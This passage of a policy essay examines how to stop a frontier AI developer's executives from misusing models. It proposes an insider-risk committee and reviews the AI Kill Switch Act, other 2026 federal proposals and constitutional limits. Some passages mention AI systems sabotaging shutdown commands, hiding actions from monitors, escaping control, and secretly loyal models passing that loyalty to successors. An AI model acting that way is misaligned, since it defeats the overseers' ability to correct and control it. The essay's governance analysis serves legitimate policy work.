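Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. They found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but nobody could say with confidence how much of the improvement the Act had caused. The Act's costs fell most heavily on small companies, so they are less of a concern for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

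The certificates have been less effective in criminal trials. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under this part of the Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

A chief executive would find it harder to avoid liability for a false certificate about his own use of a model. Scrushy could claim not to know what was in his company's accounts, but a chief executive who certifies that he has not used an unlogged model can hardly say that a subordinate misled him. Prosecutors would still need some evidence that he had used one, but they would not have to prove that he lacked permission.

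### Powers for an insider-risk committee

Sarbanes-Oxley makes an independent audit committee a condition of listing on a stock exchange, so it doesn't bind a private company. A rule for AI should apply to every large frontier developer, listed or not. It might give the board committee these powers:

> 1. A large frontier developer shall have an insider-risk committee of at least three directors. No member may be an officer or employee, be a close relative of an officer, or depend financially on an officer or controlling shareholder.
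> 2. The committee shall hire its own technical and legal staff, at the developer's expense. No officer may instruct or dismiss them.
> 3. The committee and its staff may take any record of model use, training, permissions or computing power directly from the logging system or its outside custodian. They may meet any auditor, evaluator or employee without management present.
> 4. No one may dismiss, demote or cut the pay of the head of security, the head of internal audit or an independent approver without the committee's consent.
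> 5. The committee may suspend any person's access to any model, including the chief executive's, for up to 30 days while it investigates.
> 6. Every three months, the chief executive and each officer who can assign computing power shall certify to the committee that they have not used a frontier model without the use being logged, or directed one to purposes they have concealed from the board.
> 7. If the committee has reasonable grounds to believe that an officer has misused a frontier model, it shall notify the regulator within 72 hours. Any member may do so if the others refuse.

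The third paragraph responds to what happened at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank. SB 53 already requires companies to pass some employees' reports to directors every quarter, but a committee that can read the records itself doesn't have to wait for someone to complain. The committee's staff would check the ledger of computing power and the list of changed permissions each week, and the members would read few records themselves.

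The fourth paragraph will probably be the least popular with chief executives, who will argue that they can't be responsible for security if they can't choose who runs it. They would be partly right, since a head of security may be bad at the job. The committee should consent to a dismissal on ordinary grounds, usually within a few days. That delay would be a nuisance in most companies, but a serious obstacle to a chief executive who needed to remove the head of security immediately.

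### Testing the committee on two cases

In the private-access case, the committee's staff would find the unlogged interface within a week. They could question the head of infrastructure and the engineer who objected, without the chief executive in the room. His excuse about lawsuits might keep METR's evaluators out, but it is weaker against directors, because Delaware courts generally treat them as clients of the company's lawyers alongside the company. He normally can't withhold information about the company's lawsuits from them, and if the lawsuits are his own, he is using company property for private business.

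The committee could then suspend his access and have the interface closed, but it would not know what he had already asked the model. The certificate helps a little, because if he had used the model this way for more than three months, he would already have had to admit it or sign a false statement.

The suspension works only if the people who run the permissions system obey the committee and not the chief executive. The committee should have its own signed key that can block an account, and its staff should try it on a director's test account before anyone needs it.

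Of all the safeguards, the committee is best suited to the redirected-agents case. Its weekly ledger would show that one executive had authorised a fifth of the company's agents. If he described their work as government relations and security research, the staff could read the agents' instructions and see that they named particular politicians and a ministry.

An executive might spread the work across five loyal subordinates, so that each appeared to control 4% of the agents. The ledger should therefore also add up everything under each senior executive. That would expose the total, but the total might look normal for the head of a large division, so the staff would also have to inspect a sample of the projects.

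The directors have some choice about what to do next. They could decide that the company should campaign openly against the politicians, within the law, but they could not approve a break-in at the ministry. If the chief executive hadn't known about the projects, he would probably stop them himself. If he had approved them, the committee would need the support of the rest of the board, which might include several of his friends.

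### A founder who controls the votes

A chief executive who is a founder with 61% of the votes could get a suspension of his access reversed without breaking any rule in the draft. If the committee suspended his access on Monday, he could vote its members off the board by Wednesday. On Thursday, their replacements could conclude that the matter was a misunderstanding and restore his access.

The committee would at least have time to warn the regulator, and its members could do so on Monday. A further rule could give them longer:

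> 8. The removal of a committee member takes effect 30 days after the developer notifies the regulator and gives its reasons. Until then, the member keeps all the powers in this section.

The founder could wait a month, but his access would stay suspended in the meantime, and he would have to explain in writing why he had dismissed the people investigating him. A founder who had used the model only for convenience would probably give it up. One close to seizing power might ignore the suspension, and by then the company's own directors could do little about it.

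A legislature could also let someone else choose at least one member of the insider-risk committee. Anthropic's trust goes further and elects a majority of the whole board. Italian law reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate nominated by minority shareholders. If a founder controls a developer, its other shareholders could likewise elect one committee member, whom only they could remove. In a private company, the other shareholders may be the founder's friends and early backers, so it would be better to have a trust with no financial stake choose that member.

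The reserved seat would leave almost all of a founder's control in place. He could not stop the minority's director from reading the logs or calling the regulator, but he could outvote that director on everything else and still decide what to build, whom to hire and when to release a model. Founders will still object that investors knew what they were buying, and that control lets them resist shareholders who care only about the next quarter's profits. Anthropic defends its own structure partly by arguing that it protects the company's mission from such pressure.

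## Who would enforce these rules, and who could abuse them?

A board committee can warn a regulator that a chief executive is misusing the company's models, but the warning only helps if the regulator can stop him. A fine won't stop him if he is ready to seize power, because he expects to control the people who would collect it and faces much worse if he fails. This is the strongest objection to regulating insiders, and it holds for any rule that only punishes people afterwards.

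Other rules work before the insider succeeds. A server that won't run a guardrail-free model until two people approve the request stops him whether or not he fears punishment. A log sent to an outside custodian every hour can alert people who can still act. The threat of prison may also still deter his helpers.

Frequent checks matter more than severe penalties here. Suppose that his plan needs 26 weeks of secret use, and that a weekly review has a 10% chance of exposing it each time. The chance that he gets through all 26 reviews is

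0.9²⁶ ≈ 6%

A single audit with a 50% chance of exposing an insider would leave him a 50% chance of escaping detection. The 6% figure understates his chance of passing repeated weekly checks, because a disguise that fools the reviewers one week will probably fool them the next. But even a fairly weak check is useful if he has to keep passing it.

### How early each sanction acts

| Measure | When it can first take effect | On a chief executive ready to seize power | On the people he needs |
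|---|---|---|---|
| Required approvals and automatic logs | Before or during the misuse | Block or expose him | Give them a reason to refuse |
| Order halting internal use | Hours or days after someone reports him | Stops him if somebody else can carry it out | They must choose whether to obey |
| Injunction | Hours or days after a judge sees evidence | Little, if he ignores courts | Contempt of court if they help him |
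| Personal liability | Threat at once, trial usually years later | Little | Strong |
| Fine on the company | Usually months or years later | Almost none | Little |

Fines are more useful if they grow every day. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the larger fine is more than a third of daily revenue. Even if the chief executive didn't care, the board would want to know why the company was paying.

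Personal penalties often come late. In January 2020, a US bank regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million, more than three years after he resigned. But bank regulators can suspend an officer immediately if a bank or its depositors need protection, and the officer then has ten days to ask a court to stay the suspension. A similar power over frontier developers would let a regulator cut off one executive's access while everyone else kept working. Since this would disrupt the company little, a court could reasonably allow it on less evidence than it would require to allow the shutdown of a whole model.

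Injunctions can be quick too. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, for up to 14 days at first. The order binds the company's employees once they know about it, so a head of infrastructure who kept a private interface open in violation of it would be in contempt of court. SB 53 lets covered employees seek an injunction against retaliation, but it provides only civil penalties for breaches of a developer's main duties. California's attorney general might have to seek an injunction against such a breach under another law, such as the state's unfair competition statute.

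Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer itself would carry out an order to halt internal use of a model, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. If the person misusing the model runs the company, the government would be asking that person to switch it off. The regulator should therefore also send the order to the board's insider-risk committee and the data centre's operator, since they may be able to cut off the computers. The bill sensibly requires the developer to preserve the model's weights and operational records, which investigators would need.

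### What a government could do with these powers

A government with the power to halt a model could abuse it. In June 2026, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors say the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to the models because of their advanced hacking capabilities, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports. That worry may have been justified, but the suspension shows that the government can already stop a frontier model without a frontier-AI statute that specifies what evidence it needs or how long a halt may last.

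A president could abuse such a power by halting every leading model except one controlled by an ally. The government, citing safety, would then have given that ally the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

The other powers carry similar risks. A government that held a developer's logs could find out which employees had complained about it and study the company's trade secrets. Officials working inside the company might copy the weights, or have someone train a secret loyalty to the president into the next model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that a mandatory kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He gave no figures, and nobody has any, but the June suspension shows that the government would use the power.

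A government can also protect an executive it likes. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Five days later, the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reversed its position by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The case did not concern misuse of an AI model, but a president could similarly press an AI developer's board to reinstate a chief executive whom an insider-risk committee had suspended.

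SB 53 would offer limited protection against a company executive and a president who were working together, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The federal government's own lawyers would decide first what was lawful, and a court might not rule for months. A legislature could narrow the exclusion to activities that a named official has authorised in writing, with a copy sent to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

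### Conditions on a power to halt

Refusing to give the government any of these powers would leave the board and the courts to deal with a dangerous chief executive alone. A better answer is to attach conditions:

An order to halt a model, or to suspend a person's access to one, would have to state the evidence for it, the systems or people it covers and the date it ends. An emergency order would lapse after seven days unless a federal judge confirmed it. On the day it issued an order, the agency would have to send a copy to the developer's insider-risk committee, the attorney general of the developer's home state and the leaders of both parties in each house of Congress. It would have to give the same notice if it dropped an investigation of a developer's officer or exempted an officer from any rule. No official could use these powers to copy, alter or use a developer's weights, and officials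 who work inside a developer would be subject to the same approvals and logs as its staff.

The second condition is a compromise between two current proposals in Washington. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, and only by asking a federal judge in the District of Columbia. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block a model's release and leaving the company to challenge the decision in court. Asking a judge first better guards against abuse, but the judge might refuse a request based on thin early evidence of a plot. A seven-day halt allows enough time to secure the logs and limits the damage if the halt was made in bad faith.

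Courts can restrain a president fairly quickly when the facts are public. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A secret order to an AI company would take longer to reach a court, because challengers would first have to learn of it.

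That is why the third condition is included. It resembles the law on covert action, which lets a president restrict notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, four from each party. But after a briefing on secret surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate the programme, partly because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff. Legislators who receive notices about AI models would have the same problem unless they had a few technical advisers with security clearances.

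Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, so the notices should be short and contain no model outputs or security details.

The fourth condition covers inaction, which is harder to challenge than an order because courts rarely force an agency to pursue a case it has dropped. If the opposition's leaders and a state attorney general know that the agency has dropped a case, they can at least ask why and start their own inquiries.

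Federal watchdogs can't enforce these rules alone. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later held that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A president can't dismiss a state's attorney general or pardon state crimes. If a state made it a crime to build a hidden loyalty into a model, a president could not pardon the person who built one for him.

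State officials may abuse their powers too. An attorney general who is running for governor might see political advantage in a long fight with an unpopular AI company. Legislatures could reduce that risk by letting states demand records, seek penalties and ask courts for orders, but allowing only a federal judge to order a nationwide halt. Like the states, the European Commission is outside the US president's control, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

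### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has passed no binding statute on frontier models, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Much of the debate in Washington has been about preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state law. In 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override the state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

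Several proposals would set federal rules:

- **The Great American AI Act**, a House draft from June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
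- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, grew out of that draft. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.
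- **The Senate's duty-of-care bill** would make companies design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.
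- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their systems. It is still in committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could prevent a state from requiring auditors to examine an executive's use of a model. A state might still be able to require two approvals or an insider-risk committee, because neither falls under those three subjects. In November, Trahan published an outline of changes that would keep state laws more protective than the federal law and override only weaker ones. By late November, she had not published the revised text, and Obernolte had not endorsed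 the changes.

On 30 November, Amodei set out his own five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Apart from embedded evaluators, he wants:

- risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when it releases one;
- testing and audits by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block release, internal training or internal use by a defined procedure;
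- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and a power to stop training or deployment if a company doesn't meet them.

Amodei would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This would leave states more power than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would override some of their laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. thezvi supports him on both points but doubts that required risk reports would constrain companies much, because he can't see how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

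### Do these proposals cover a developer's own leaders?

None of the proposals names misuse by a developer's own leaders in its published or reported provisions.

The Kill Switch Act is triggered by an AI system's behaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding actions from monitors or pursuing a goal the developer never intended. The last trigger fits the model in the hidden-loyalty case quite well. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside users, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A model about to be released has earned nothing, so the bill wouldn't cover it unless officials count it as a new version of an old system. The bill also doesn't cover a model that only the chief executive uses, or the internal agents in the redirected-agents case if the company doesn't sell them. If the company does sell them, their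 behaviour still may not meet a trigger, because they are doing what an executive told them to do.

The June draft used a definition of catastrophic risk close to SB 53's, including the condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft would allow a halt only if there were an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control would cause harm on about the same scale as in SB 53. An executive's use of a model for blackmail would meet none of these conditions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Ted Cruz, a negotiator in the Senate talks, described the catastrophic risks at issue as biological or nuclear threats.

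A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September comes closest to mentioning a seizure of power. It would ban AI that could dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". But this wording doesn't address who might direct the AI.

Two of Amodei's principles might still help, though they weren't designed for this problem. A risk assessment at the start of internal use would record who can use a new model, if the rules required it. The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, but it would also delay when a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to a successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Auditors who often miss planted behaviours would prefer a longer wait.

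### Would the rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argued that Anthropic was driving a wave of state regulation that harmed start-ups. Large companies can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Sacks also objected to a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

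Supporters of regulation reply that the rules don't apply to start-ups. The heaviest state duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company of that size can easily afford an independent committee and an outside log custodian. The rules also restrict the personal conduct of the executives who are supposedly trying to capture the regulator. A revenue threshold alone misses rich new companies with few customers. However, Anthropic's proposed framework would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

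Sacks's objection is stronger against a power to halt models, because a large company with friends in government could lobby to have a competitor's models halted. Sacks is also right that different rules in different states impose costs. A federal minimum would reduce those costs only if most states chose not to exceed it.

### The next Congress

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump opposes new rules. In September he called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and he argues that strict rules would let China catch up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

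Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The parties seem much more likely to agree on biological weapons than on executives who seize power, particularly if the president suspects that an agreement on such executives is aimed at his allies.

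The states may act sooner. In November, Democrats also won full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects political speech by companies, as the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). A statute therefore probably couldn't bar a developer's agents from writing attacks on politicians. It could more safely bar an executive from hiding the agents' activities from the board, because that rule would apply regardless of the message. Some courts have also treated computer code as speech, so the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case might argue that training a model is expression. An offence of deceiving the organisation that relies on the model would be closer to fraud, which the Constitution doesn't protect. A statute that defined loyalty by the political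 opinions a model expressed would be much harder to defend in court.

Companies can also object to disclosure rules as compelled speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have readily upheld requirements that businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, but they are more suspicious of compelled opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer might likewise persuade a court that the state can't make it publish an opinion on how likely its chief executive is to try to seize power. It would have a weaker case against disclosing a fact, such as how many people used a guardrail-free model last quarter. A legislature should therefore ask mainly for figures and records, and have the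 most sensitive ones sent to regulators in confidence.

The Fourth Amendment limits searches of company records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, but AI may not qualify. A statute should let a developer quickly contest a demand for its logs while the custodian keeps them safe.

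*Braswell v. United States* (1988) bars an executive from withholding company records on the ground that they would incriminate him. He might claim the privilege against self-incrimination if the law required him to certify that he had not misused a model, but declining to sign would alert the committee almost as well as a confession.

Courts also limit how broadly federal agencies can read their statutes. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency couldn't safely stretch a law about models that escape control to cover a chief executive who seizes control of one, so Congress would have to write that power into the statute.

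It would also be hard to make the enforcer independent of the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss the single head of a powerful agency. The president can already dismiss the secretaries of commerce and homeland security at will.

Large fines may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal. If the same reasoning applied to the Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day, the government might have to wait for a trial to collect it. A judge could act much sooner by holding a disobedient executive in contempt and jailing him until he complied.
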